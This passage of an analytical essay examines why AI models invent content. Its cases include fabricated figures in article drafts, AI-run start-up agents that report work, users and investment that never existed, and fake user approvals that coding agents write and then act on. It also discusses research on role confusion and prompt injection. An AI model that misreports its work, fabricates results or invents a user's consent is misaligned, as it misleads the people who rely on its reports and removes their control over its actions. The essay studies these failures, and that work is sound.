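Evan Ratliff, a journalist who has built a company out of AI agents, raises a related objection in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). Models respond to very small changes in their instructions, and Anthropic hasn't released the full prompt for the shop, so in his view outsiders can't tell how much of the drama was staged. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces an excerpt that describes the model as the owner of a vending machine. An owner has suppliers and contracts, so the role may have encouraged some of what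 followed. But the role doesn't include anyone named Sarah, and the people who ran the shop were also surprised.

### Drafts with nothing to consult

Aritomo Fukuda runs a small software business alone and isn't a native speaker of English. Claude drafts his articles, and he corrects them. In one draft, about how changes in AI prices affect companies like his, Claude wrote that "we" had audited the text sent to a model in one part of the product and cut it by about 40 per cent with no loss of quality. Fukuda reports in *AI Drafted My Article. It Invented a Number About Me* that he had never carried out such an audit or measured any such saving.

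He caught the number by asking where it had come from, and found that it had no source. He thinks his half-formed instructions left a gap and that Claude filled it with what a credible founder might have written there. This resembles the engagement figures that Sonnet 3.7 made up when an email needed a number.

An editor with the draft and the complete chat log could have seen that Fukuda never gave Claude the figure. But the editor would still have had to ask him whether he had ever run an audit, because he could have run one without mentioning it to Claude.

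Fukuda's correction still gives the impression that he measured something. The published version replaced the figure with a sentence that begins "The savings vary by pipeline". If he hadn't run an audit, it's unclear which savings he means. He openly says that Claude also drafted his article about the mistake, and he asks readers to tell him about anything he missed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, quotes a similar complaint from Peter Wildeford that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Whether or not the model does this deliberately, the recipient will hold the sender responsible for what the email says.

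A poster in the forum thread *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript* describes a video in which a reporter asks ChatGPT for help with a podcast transcript before he has uploaded the podcast. ChatGPT produces a transcript anyway, and when he objects, it insists that he uploaded the file and that the transcript is accurate.

The evidence is second-hand, since the posters are discussing a video and give no log of the chat. They also disagree about whether the reporter wanted ChatGPT to make a transcript or only to clean one up. If their description is right, ChatGPT invented both the words on the podcast and an upload by the user. The upload is easier to check, because a log would show whether a file had arrived. It also matters more to an outsider, because an invented upload would make a bad transcript look like the result of poor audio when there was nothing to transcribe.

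### How a false report becomes a memory

Ratliff's agents show what can happen when software saves such inventions. In June 2025, he began building HurumoAI, a start-up where all the other founders and staff were AI agents, and recorded the results for his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents could phone, email and chat on Slack, but at first they remembered almost nothing from one channel to the next. In a clip played in Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Megan, one of the two AI co-founders, discusses whether to call the company DataSync, although she and Ratliff had already settled on HurumoAI.

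With help from Maty Bohacek, a student and AI researcher at Stanford, Ratliff gave the agents a shared memory in the form of a Google document that recorded everything each had said and done. Megan could now remember the company's name, but the document also preserved whatever an agent made up.

The chief executive, Kyle Law, is the clearest example. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he had given Kyle a role in a sentence or two, as a start-up type who was thinking of founding a company. When he then phoned Kyle and asked about his background, Kyle said he had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in Kyle's instructions. The software added the conversation to a document called "Kyle's memory". In later conversations Kyle read about Stanford in the document and mentioned it again, and the software saved those conversations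 too.

By early 2026, Ratliff put the document at about 300 pages. Someone who searched it for "Stanford" would presumably find many entries on different dates that seem to corroborate each other. But they all go back to one phone call in which a model answered a question it had no information about. To find that out, the reader would have to trace the claim to its earliest appearance and check whether anything outside the conversation supported it.

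Part of Kyle's character came from a real instruction. In Masters of Scale, Ratliff recalls writing near the top of the document that Kyle gets up at six and checks the markets. Kyle began calling himself a "rise and grind" guy, and the description built on itself in the same way. The file therefore contained both a real instruction and a made-up degree, and after enough repetitions the wording of an entry no longer shows whether it was invented.

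The agents also invented reports of their work, which can do more harm than a false degree for a fictional executive. One phoned Ratliff to say that the company had carried out user testing and had 200 users, all of which was made up. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents phoning unprompted to tell him about things they claimed to have done that day but hadn't. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, adds that Ash, the technology chief, reported in detail a 40 per cent improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed an investment of at least a million dollars.

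A complete memory doesn't reliably prevent this. An agent can tell from a missing entry that work never happened, but only if it searches the whole document, and Ratliff's agents drew on unpredictable parts of theirs. When they couldn't find something, they often made up the answer, which the software then saved. After that, even a full search would find an entry for the invented work.

Rock-Torcivia writes that a fabrication became a permanent fact in the agents' memory. It did stay in the memory document, but the agents used what was recorded there inconsistently. Kyle's file recorded that he was an AI, for example, yet he still occasionally denied it. A false entry may therefore resurface at any time, even after people have stopped looking for it.

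There is no good figure for how often the agents invented things. Ratliff guessed about 10 per cent. In the interview transcript, he recalls telling himself, "Well, like, 10 percent" of it is made up. People also tidy what they quote. Rock-Torcivia quotes the remark without "Well, like", the only sign of how rough the number was, so the figure reads as an estimate.

A false memory can also start as a correctly labelled placeholder. Tekofsky describes how o3, when it got stuck setting up a Twitter account in the AI Village, proposed a placeholder name and password. This was harmless as long as the notes identified them as placeholders, but she suspected that the label would disappear as the software compressed o3's memory, leaving what looked like a real account. She found that o3 invented such data and later treated it as real far more often than the other agents did, although she gives no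 count. Its placeholders were also unusually plausible. For example, when asked to make a personal website, it invented a person named Alex Doe to put on it.

Outsiders can also add memories. According to Ratliff, a stranger could write to Kyle as an old friend and mention a trip they had supposedly taken together. Kyle would agree that it had been a great time and say where they had eaten. The software would then save the exchange to Kyle's memory, including the false friendship and at least one restaurant that only Kyle had mentioned. Ratliff found this very difficult to stop.

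## Why a model fills a gap in a conversation

In most of the live sessions, the invented text appeared where something was missing, such as the user's answer or a tool's result. A model continues the text in its context window in the same way whether or not something is missing.

### Predicting the user's side

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the tokens before it. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a text of n tokens, the probabilities multiply:

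P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for who is speaking. Role markers are tokens too, so they affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. But the model computes the user's next word in the same way as its own.

Suppose a model has just written "Shall I commit this progress?" and the marker for a user's turn comes next. In this made-up example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, the comma after it 0.5, "go" 0.4 and "ahead" 0.95. The product is about 0.11, so the model would begin the user's reply with "Yes, go ahead" about one time in nine. A question like "is the hotel one refundable" would be far less likely, since a user could ask so many other things. Approvals are among the easiest user messages to predict, which may be why several of the invented messages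 contain one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that any probability distribution over texts implies a distribution of completions for each opening that can occur in it. They argue that errors arise because developers fit the model to the overall pattern of language, and some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. They don't blame errors on writing one word at a time, because human speakers do that too. So "autocomplete" explains why a model always has a continuation available, but not why the continuation is false.

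In Young's forum thread about invented messages, one reader guessed that Anthropic had trained Claude to predict users as well. Another replied that this would take no special training, because a base model (a model before its chat training) should be able to predict any kind of text. The commenter said that without role markers, such a model can't tell that the text is a conversation. After a request to explain language models to a five-year-old, it might write the same request for a six-year-old and then a seven-year-old. The commenter reported seeing base models do this many times.

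### How a turn normally ends

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it, partly on example conversations that include the role markers. The model learns to write a reply after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then a marker that ends the turn. It has to predict this end marker like any other token. When it does, the software stops the model and waits for the user. Most software also stops the model if it writes the marker that opens a user's turn. Without these stop markers, the model could write both sides of the conversation indefinitely.

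Post-training therefore leaves the model able to write the user's lines. It makes the model very likely to produce the end marker at the right moment, and the harness stops generation when the marker appears. This may not be reliable enough in a long session. An agent that runs unattended for days can write 1,000 replies. If it missed the marker once in 10,000 replies (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one miss in those 1,000 would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

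That sum treats each reply as independent, but Dwyer's errors came in a cluster. This suggests that something about the session or the software version made errors more likely for a while, although two sessions from one user aren't enough to identify it.

### When the marker, the input or the user is missing

Suppose the model asks whether to commit and then fails to write the end marker. It has to keep writing, and in a transcript a question is usually followed by the other speaker's label and an answer. If the model writes the special marker for a user's turn, a well-built harness stops it there. But the model can also write "Human:" as ordinary text, and a harness that checks only for the special marker will let it continue. The model then writes an answer. The context window now contains a question and what looks like a user's approval, and the most likely continuation is to carry out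 the approved action. Both Young's examples and the Cursor report include the label "Human:".

An empty input causes a different problem, because the harness opens the assistant's turn with nothing to answer. The probabilities for the next token still add up to one, so the model must choose a token, even if it is only the end marker. The correct reply is "Nothing came through", but the model may instead give a reply that would suit the message or tool result that is normally there. Saved notes and earlier results make some of those replies more likely than others. Nicholls got both kinds of reply to "see the below".

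Software can also create a gap by losing a message the user typed. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.205 list a fix for a bug that did this. If a user sent a message while Claude was working and the turn then reached its limit, the message could disappear without any notice. The model would then have no sign of a message the user remembered sending.

A background notice is harder for the model to handle because it fills the place where the user's message would go. Suppose the model has asked for permission to commit and stopped. A command then finishes, and the harness sends a notice that starts the model again. The notice doesn't answer the question, so the correct reply would be something like "The tests have finished. I'm still waiting for your decision on the commit." But in most conversations, a question gets an answer before work resumes. Because the notice has already prompted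 the model to resume, a continuation that first supplies the missing answer fits the usual pattern. Once the model has written "Yes, go ahead and commit!", every later token also depends on that line.

This account fits the two commit cases well, but it is still a reconstruction. To confirm it, someone would have to run the same sessions many times, with and without the notice, and count the invented approvals. No one has published such a count for Claude Code.

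### Harness, model or style

People who discuss these cases disagree about where the fault lies. Dwyer argued in April that it seemed to be in the harness, which was "somehow labelling internal reasoning messages as coming from the user". He considered this a different kind of bug from hallucination. His explanation accounts for the strangest part of his case, which is that Claude was certain Dwyer had written the order to deploy. If the harness had stored that line under the user's role, Claude was correctly reading a mislabelled record.

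The wording of the invented lines fits less well. A model's reasoning tends to talk about the user, in phrases such as "The user wants", whereas the invented lines in Dwyer's sessions address Claude directly, as a user would. A message from another agent might fit better. When Dwyer first described the problem in January, he thought Claude had begun to use subagents more often and less well, but he offered no evidence that a subagent had written either line.

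Others think the model wrote the messages itself. The commenter who explained base models in Young's thread thought that Claude had misread or broken the role markers and continued as if it were inside the user's turn, but didn't know how that would happen. Cursor's staff later confirmed something close to this in their own product, and found both the model and the harness at fault. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the Cursor user proposed that the agent accept only what came through the chat input as user instructions, and stop and ask if anything else looked like a user message. This would work whether the model or the harness had started the problem, and the software can identify what came through the chat input without relying on the model.

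A third explanation is that the model judges who is speaking by how the text sounds. The best evidence comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026). In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they put passages of ordinary, non-conversational web text under each of five role labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the label. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the difference the label made.

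The probe estimates the probability that each token is part of a model's reasoning. It was tested on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| Labels on the conversation | Average reasoning score of the passages written as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% |

With the correct labels, the user's text scored 3 per cent on this measure and the assistant's answers 5 per cent, so the probe could separate the speakers in a real conversation. Removing the labels barely changed the score for the reasoning passages. Even when labelled as the user's, they scored only 2 per cent as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style affect the same internal signal, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict. They found a similar pattern in several models, where user-style text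 labelled as tool output scored below 20 per cent as tool output.

If this carries over to Claude, it could mistake a line it invented for the user's, even when the harness had correctly labelled the line as Claude's. "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is" sounds like a user, and that might outweigh the label. The experiments don't show this directly. The detailed results come from one conversation and one model, and nobody asked the model who had written what. A probe can also find information inside a model that the model doesn't use in its answers. Style might explain why the model later attributes the line to someone else, but not why it wrote the line.

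An investigator could settle most of this from the stored requests and replies. A harness sends the model a labelled text, receives a raw reply, and sends another labelled text that includes the reply. The investigator would need the raw reply where the invented line should have first appeared, and the request that followed it.

| Raw reply from the model | Label on the line in the next request | What happened |
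|---|---|---|
| Contains the line | User | The model wrote it and the harness mislabelled it |
| Contains the line | Assistant | The model wrote it, and any later claim that the user did is the model's own error |
| Doesn't contain the line | User | The harness or another program inserted it |

If Dwyer's explanation is right, the same line will be marked as reasoning in the raw reply and as the user's in the next request. If the label is correct and the model still attributes the line to the user, the investigator can test the style explanation by rewording the line to sound typical of Claude, keeping its label and meaning the same, and replaying the request many times. If Claude then recognises the line as its own much more often than it did with the original wording, style was part of the cause.

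A screenshot can't replace these records. Even a saved transcript may be unreliable, because it is written by the same harness that may have mislabelled the line. The request that reached the model is better evidence of the label the model received.

Without such records, a rare error could still come from ordinary software. People sometimes argue that it must come from the model, because ordinary software repeats its mistakes whenever the same conditions return. But some conditions are themselves rare or hard to notice, as Anthropic found with one of its own bugs that spring.

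### Reasoning that went missing

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains why users had found Claude Code worse over the previous weeks. One of the three causes was a change meant to make old sessions quicker to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software cleared even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

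The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A separate change to how the software displayed reasoning had hidden the bug in most command-line sessions. A harness bug can therefore be intermittent and hard to reproduce, so a fault's rarity is weak evidence that the model caused it.

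Anthropic called stale sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open as he wrote. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. For someone who works like that, the bug would have affected much of the day's work.

A model that loses its earlier reasoning could plausibly invent history. Suppose a model has edited a file and someone asks why, but the reasoning behind the edit is gone. The model can still see the edit and the question, and "you asked me to" is a very common explanation for an edit, so it might say that even if nobody asked. Anthropic reports that this bug caused forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, but doesn't mention invented user messages.

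The bug also can't explain most of the known cases. Dwyer's sessions took place in January, before the bug existed. Young's example came from Opus 4.7, but the bug affected only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The Cursor session used another harness. The commit case from the end of March matches the bug's dates and affected models, but the excerpt doesn't show whether that session had ever been idle for an hour.

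Some models also lose earlier reasoning by design. In another post, Young described testing this in Claude Code with Opus 4.8. He had the model solve a problem in its reasoning, then asked for the solution on the next turn. The model replied that it couldn't retrieve the solution. Young doesn't fully trust this result, since the model may have given the answer he seemed to expect.

A reader described a cleverer test, in which they asked a version of Opus to make up a story in its reasoning and describe it on the next turn. They generated the description twice, then had the model make up a new story and generated two descriptions of that one. As the reader remembered it, the descriptions within each pair were similar. If the model had lost access to the story, it would have invented a new one each time, and the descriptions should have matched less often. This suggests that the reasoning was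 still available, though the model's visible reply might also have given hints about the story, and the reader didn't say which interface they had used.

The two results may both be right. According to Anthropic's account of the April bug, Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records that a later version removed a fix that had kept reasoning in certain resumed conversations, so that this reasoning "can now be dropped". Whether a model can still read its reasons for an action therefore depends on the version and on when the session began.

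One of the causes in the April report was a line that Anthropic had added to the system prompt to limit the length of Claude's messages. When Anthropic later tested the prompt line by line, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, although the model's weights had not changed. Willison's summary of the report, that "the models themselves were not to blame", is fair for the lost reasoning, but in this case the effects of the model and the harness are harder to separate. An invented message can also depend on both, because the model writes it and the harness sets up the conditions.

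### What the release notes establish

Claude Code's release notes are the closest thing to an official position on the invented messages. Until version 2.1.183 (June 2026), the software treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic calls from other programs) as keyboard input. Anthropic reclassified them as task notifications so they could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where the software determines which actions need the user's permission.

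Dwyer was therefore right that the harness could treat other text as the user's. The fix doesn't show that this happened in his sessions or in nathell's. A scheduled message normally carries text prepared in advance, so it is unlikely to have congratulated nathell on a discovery made minutes earlier. But it could have been mistaken for an approval even if no human or model had written the word "yes".

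In the same release, Claude Code began prompting the model once more when a turn contained only reasoning and no visible answer. This is a sensible fix, but it means a prompt can restart the model when the user hasn't typed anything.

Version 2.1.205, from 8 July, is more relevant to the commit cases because it changed the notices about background tasks. Anthropic evidently thought clearer notices would help, which supports the view that the notices were part of the problem. Anthropic also called the approvals "fabricated", which suggests that their text didn't come from a mislabelled human message.

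But a clearer label would help under any of the three explanations. It could correct a misleading role, make the model less likely to write an invented approval next, or give the model evidence about the source of a line that sounds like the user. Anthropic did not publish how often the problem occurred before or after the change. The release note also covers only approvals that Claude acts on, so Claude might still write one and then ignore it. The fix doesn't apply to Dwyer's typo case, in which he mentions no background notice.

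A week later, Anthropic changed how Claude reports on background agents that are still running. Claude now gives their status and waits for them to finish "instead of fabricating results". This confirms users' complaints that Claude had sometimes reported results before they existed. The entry doesn't specify whether Anthropic changed the instructions, the timing or something else, so readers can't determine the cause of the error from it.

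Other entries show that the company was still deciding where to put text that no user typed. On 1 July it specified that a subagent should treat messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary instructions, but never as the user's approval. Two days later it stopped using a system role in the middle of conversations for the harness's reminders to Claude Sonnet 5, and gave no reason. In November it moved text that an add-on attaches to a prompt from a system message to the user's turn. Someone who studies sessions from different months can't assume that the user role means the same thing in all of them.

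### When a guess pays

Markers and labels explain how a model comes to write in someone else's place, but not why it so rarely says "I don't know" when someone asks about something missing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models rewards guessing. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

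Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose the model thinks its best guess has a probability p of being right. The expected score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Answering "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program work.

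They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from a guess is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula. If a model is 60 per cent sure, the expected score from a guess is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should leave the question blank. At 75 per cent the expected score is 0. At 90 per cent it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

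The rule works only if the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show a good match before reinforcement learning and a worse one afterwards. Under the rule, a model with 90 per cent confidence in an invented event will still report it.

The argument is also about the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points. It isn't based on an experiment in which researchers trained similar models under both rules and compared how often they made things up. Kalai and colleagues write only that optimising for such tests "may" foster hallucinations.

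For conversation history, the comparison is closest when the model has no record to consult. A question about a deleted turn, like one about a stranger's birthday, has many plausible answers, and general knowledge won't identify the right one. A grader who gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I can no longer read that part" encourages the model to guess. A specific answer also has a better chance of full marks than a vague one, which may explain invented details as exact as Fukuda's 40 per cent. His case had no grader, so the incentive could only have affected the model through its earlier training.

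The comparison is weaker when the log is still in the context window, because the model could find the answer by reading it. Kalai and colleagues do cover errors that contradict the prompt. They asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. A model may likewise misreport a conversation that is in its context window unless it goes back through the messages, as Claude did when two searches showed that Huber's prompt injection didn't exist. An incentive to guess may make a model less likely to check, but the letter-counting example doesn't test this.

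An inserted prompt in a live session is even less like an exam question, because nobody asked the model what the user would say and it earns no test points for the user's line. Grading may still create a related incentive. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking for clarification either. On a coding test with nobody to answer, an agent that asks "Shall I commit this?" and waits gets zero, the same as one that fails. Training on many such tasks could teach a model to carry on without an answer, but not necessarily to write the answer under the user's name. Dwyer's flight search also counts against this explanation, because the invented user message there told Claude to stop.

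## Why a model changes a conversation when it rewrites or summarises it

Missing text explains many invented messages, but a model can also change a conversation when it has the full text. For example, when a user pastes in a log and asks for a readable version, the model may add a question nobody asked or make a decision look more reasoned than it was.

When a model returns a tidied transcript, it writes the whole text again, including the sentences that needed no correction, whereas a person editing a file changes only some of the words. The original transcript makes the original wording likely, but the instruction, the lines the model has already rewritten and the edited conversations in its training data can make a smoother wording even more likely.

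*Mind the Pause* (2026), a paper on correcting speech transcripts, explains that most earlier systems tagged fillers and other disfluencies and then deleted them. Such a system may delete a word that mattered, but every word it leaves was in the original. Deletion alone can't turn the remaining text into fluent sentences, so some newer methods have a language model rewrite it. The result is easier to read, but it may contain words that nobody said.

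### What tidying does to an exchange

In this invented exchange, the user hesitates, repeats himself and changes his mind. He begins, "so my landlord, no wait. can i paint a rented flat". The model replies that it depends on the lease and many leases require written permission. The user writes, "ok but can i paint it". The model replies, "I can't tell without seeing the lease. If you paint without permission, the landlord may keep part of your deposit." The user writes, "fine, bedroom blue then. actually no forget it ill get a rug", and the model replies that a rug avoids the problem.

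A model told to clean this up might return a version in which the user asks, "Can I paint a rented flat?" and gets the same answer about the lease. He then asks, "What happens if I paint without permission?" and the model tells him about the deposit. He says, "In that case I'd prefer something reversible, such as a rug," and the model agrees.

The second question is an inserted prompt. It fits the answer better than the real question did because the model wrote it with the answer already in its context window. As with the insurance remark in the budget chat, a warning that the model gave unprompted now looks like a reply to a request. The rewrite also drops the sentence "I can't tell without seeing the lease", since the user no longer asks for a verdict.

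The repeated question was also evidence that the first answer hadn't satisfied the user. A researcher who counts how often people have to ask twice would miss this case.

The model's version distorts the user's change of mind most. In the log, the user hears the warning, decides to paint anyway, and then drops the idea without giving a reason. The new version leaves out the blue bedroom, and the words "in that case" imply that the user dropped the idea because of the warning. Someone using it to study whether people follow a chatbot's advice would count this user as persuaded, although the log doesn't establish that.

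### What the instruction allows

A model's rewrite can differ from the log for three reasons: the instruction encourages changes, the model follows the conventions of the kind of text it is producing, or it is working from a summary of the conversation. A more exact instruction can help with the first two, but it can't restore wording that the model no longer has.

When a user asks a model to "clean up" a conversation, the model has to decide what counts as untidy. "Make it flow" invites more changes, because the turns of a real chat often don't follow from one another, and the model can only connect them by adding or changing words. If it adds a new question to connect two turns, it has partly done what the user asked.

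A narrow instruction doesn't always prevent unwanted changes either. Alan Jacobs, who teaches humanities at Baylor University, dictates ideas and has Claude clean up the automatic transcript. His prompt, which he gives in his blog post *against AI?*, tells Claude to punctuate the text and remove repetitions and filled pauses, "but otherwise leave the text unchanged". In one text he mentioned Mary Anne Evans, the birth name of the novelist George Eliot. Claude flagged this as an error and changed it to Marian Evans, one of several other names Eliot used.

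When Jacobs objected, Claude agreed that cleaning up a dictation didn't include checking facts. But its apology for changing the name gave his original spelling as "Mary Ann Evans", which was neither what he had written nor what Claude had changed it to. Belshaw's *One of the affordances of AI* quotes this part of the chat from a post by Jacobs and doesn't mention the new spelling.

The excerpts don't include the clean-up. Jacobs says he used his usual prompt, presumably the one on his blog. If so, the prompt prohibited the correction. Claude did announce the change, so Jacobs could reverse it. Even that careful prompt would damage the exchange about the flat, because it includes an instruction to remove repetitions, and the user's second question is a repetition.

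*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested narrow instructions on a larger scale. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to fixing the grammar without changing the content. The models significantly changed the meaning even when asked only to fix the grammar.

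In one draft, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for the cars. When Claude Haiku edited the draft for grammar, it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and the second to a statement that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the conclusion no longer follows from the reason given.

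The models could also read the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that receives advice on the argument along with an order to fix only the grammar has mixed instructions, so the results may overstate how much a model would change a text if it were simply asked to correct the grammar. But people give models similarly mixed instructions when they paste in a log with notes on the article they want to write.

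### What such texts usually contain

In a published interview, each answer fits the question before it. Editors cut hesitations, join remarks and sometimes reword a question afterwards. Case reports move from a problem to a finding and an outcome, usually without the dead ends. A model that has learned from such texts will give a low probability to a user asking the same thing twice, especially once its first few lines sound like an interview. This claim about transcripts is an inference from how models work, but there is some evidence from other kinds of writing.

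Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning by converting each essay into a set of numbers that places essays with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, regardless of which company made the model. A loose instruction can't fully explain this, because it allows changes in any direction. The models' shared writing habits are a more likely reason.

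Lewis Liu, who founded an AI company, saw something similar happen to an account of a real conversation. *I’m an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?* describes a talk that Liu and his wife had with their son's teacher about an odd mix of subjects, including the boy's maths, *War and Peace*, and British and American ways of teaching. Liu drafted a follow-up email and asked ChatGPT only to correct the grammar and tighten the language. ChatGPT rewrote it completely and told him the draft was "highlighting the wrong details" and wasn't the most effective way to engage primary school teachers. That may be good advice for most emails to teachers, but Liu wanted a record of what they had discussed.

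The instruction to "tighten" the text allowed ChatGPT to make cuts, and Liu publishes neither version, so readers can't judge how far it went beyond the request. His wife at first said the new text didn't reflect the conversation at all. After reading the chat log, she began to doubt her own memory, and so did he. Anyone who asks participants to confirm an account should therefore find out whether they have already read it.

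A model may also change a person's argument when nobody has asked for a rewrite. In a blog post from July 2026, Dennis Kennedy reproduced the end of a long session in which he had criticised the model for misrepresenting his points. The model agreed and listed the signs of the problem: an assistant changes the user's wording without saying so, broadens a claim, qualifies it before examining it, or answers a stronger claim that the user never made. It suggested asking whether the assistant had preserved the argument or quietly rewritten it.

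Kennedy doesn't print the earlier exchanges, so most of this rests on the model's own description, and a model that has received the same complaint for dozens of turns may just agree with it. In the one example in the excerpt, Kennedy asked whether there was anything else to learn from the session, and the model replied that the lesson wasn't "never use AI". He points out that he had never implied it was. Someone summarising the session from the model's replies could easily attribute that opinion to him.

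### Rewriting a rewrite

A writer may ask a model to revise an account several times, to shorten it, reorder it or change its tone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up over repeated edits. They gave each model a document and a reversible editing task. For example, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merged them back into one file in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the merged file would match the original.

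Each series consisted of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. After each trip, a program compared the result with the original. It ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, and took off points for changed or missing content. The study tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. The average loss was 50 per cent across all models and about a quarter for the three best.

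| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Large losses, meaning 10 points or more in a single round trip, made up about 80 per cent of all the damage, while many other trips left the document almost intact. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had no large loss, so a user who spot-checks several edits and finds them faithful might trust the next one too much.

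The weaker models mostly deleted content. The strongest ones mostly kept it in altered form, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing.

These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for tidied chats. The tasks required more restructuring than a clean-up does, and a score of 73 doesn't mean that 27 per cent of the sentences are false. Scores also depended heavily on length, with GPT 5.4 finishing at 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 60 on documents of about 10,000. Newer models will probably do better, given how much scores improved in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

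A model could avoid much of this by changing only selected passages, as a human editor does. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, but the models' scores fell by about another 6 points on average. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again. The researchers call their set-up basic, so a better one might still help.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times. In one example, a lorry driver is fined after his load of slabs falls off on a bend and writes off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus has been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By the fiftieth, the bus has received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it, and by the hundredth, a small car has received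 the money.

The number 50,000 appears in every version, but its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A reader who checks only whether the figures match would miss that the story is false.

That example went through Thai, which reduced accuracy the most. To measure accuracy, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each version's factual claims against the original. With Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, news articles lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

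A second experiment is more relevant to tidying text than the translation one. Models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The wording drifted quickly, while accuracy declined more steadily, with no clear end to the decline after 100 rounds.

In the translation tests, models preserved more of the original when a stricter prompt forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail, and when the software picked each token less randomly. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few people would rewrite an article 100 times, so these results are better evidence that the two changes help than of how much they help.

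People distort what they retell in similar ways. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had readers in England retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", from memory. Some retold it repeatedly, and others formed chains in which each person retold the previous person's version. The story became shorter and more conventional, with boats in place of canoes and fishing in place of seal hunting. Bartlett argued that people reconstruct a story from what they remember and what they expect. When a model tidies a log that is still in its context window, only the output is similar, because the model has the exact words and doesn't need to remember them. The comparison is closer when the model has only an earlier rewrite or summary. Even then, the original is missing because the software didn't supply it, whereas Bartlett's readers had forgotten parts of what they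 had read. Retelling a story can also change what a person later remembers, but writing a summary doesn't change the model's weights.

### When the source is already a summary

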